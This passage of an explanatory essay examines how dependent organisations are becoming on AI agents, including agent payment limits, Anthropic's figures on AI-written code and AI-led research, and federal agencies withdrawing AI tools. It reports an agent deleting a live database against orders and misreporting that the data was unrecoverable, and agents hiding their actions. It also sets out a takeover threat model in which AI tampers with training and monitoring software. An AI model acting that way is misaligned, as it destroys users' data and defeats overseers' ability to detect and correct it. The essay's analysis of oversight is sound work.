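Each of these programs does one thing. A fraud filter can block a payment but can't open an account or write to customers. An agent built on a language model can do whatever its login allows, including things nobody intended. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had ordered it to change nothing. The agent said the data couldn't be recovered, but the customer got it back.

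Companies can limit the size of each payment such agents make, but that may be too weak. An agent limited to £500 per payment could still send 20,000 payments in a day, totalling £10 million, and each payment would be unremarkable, as each of Knight's orders was. A cap on the daily total would prevent this, as would requiring a person to approve new payees.

### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

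Reviewing it all as carefully as before would be impossible. Suppose an engineer spent 20 minutes a day reading new code in 2024. Reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take

20 × 45 = 900 minutes,

or 15 hours a day. Staff must therefore be reading faster, skipping some of it or leaving part of the review to AI. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job, and automatic tests catch many mistakes that readers miss.

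Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate or understate how much of a project AI had led. Researchers could check the estimate by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' answers.

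Leading research involves more authority than writing code, because whoever leads an experiment chooses what to try next and when to stop. The estimate doesn't specify what Claude may do without asking. Planning a week of small tests that a researcher has agreed to is very different from starting an expensive training run.

Greenblatt thinks a takeover could begin inside an AI company. People who share that view should worry more about these two figures than about anything in the federal inventories. The code presumably includes software that trains, tests and monitors new models, and Greenblatt fears misaligned AIs would tamper with the training software.

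Sceptics can reply that an AI developer understands its models better than any customer does, keeps every earlier version of its code, and can undo a bad change in minutes, but these advantages help only if the developer notices the change. OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic was slow to notice the false police tip, though the agents had not used very sophisticated methods to hide what they did.

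### What nobody has measured about switching off

Governments have some experience withdrawing AI. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses into line with minimum safety practices or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA retired four such uses or moved them back into development, while 90 stayed in service. The State Department retired one pilot. A few agencies appear to have missed the deadline. These five withdrawals are weak evidence of whether agencies could withdraw tools that thousands of people rely on.

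The VA's claims tool would be a better test. In a steady queue, the number of cases waiting equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average wait. The VA had about 600,000 claims pending in July 2026, and an 81-day average implies

600,000 ÷ 81 ≈ 7,400 new claims a day.

If the average went back to 141 days, the queue would grow to

7,400 × 141 ≈ 1,040,000 claims.

By these rough figures, switching the tool off could leave more than 400,000 extra claims waiting. The estimate is too high if other changes explain part of the improvement, and too low if the department cannot return to its old speed without the 2,700 examiners it has lost. Either way, a minister would find it hard to order that over a fault that had harmed a few hundred people.

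Agencies could replace this guesswork with data by publishing how often staff overrule each system, how many of its actions nobody approves, and how many trained people could still do the work without it. They could also switch a system off for a few days and measure how long their work takes to recover. Agencies are already losing knowledge of how the systems work. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies disclosed who developed them, and FedTech reports that the tax service lost 63 employees who had been working on AI when it cut staff.

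For an AI company, the most useful figures would be the share of new code that a person has read and the share of its training and monitoring software that AI wrote. A week of research without AI would show whether the engineers could still do the work, but the company would be reluctant to try it because its competitors would keep using AI. A narrower trial, in which staff ran only the monitoring by hand, would set the company back much less. If they couldn't do this, the company would have no independent way to check the AI that it might one day need to withdraw.
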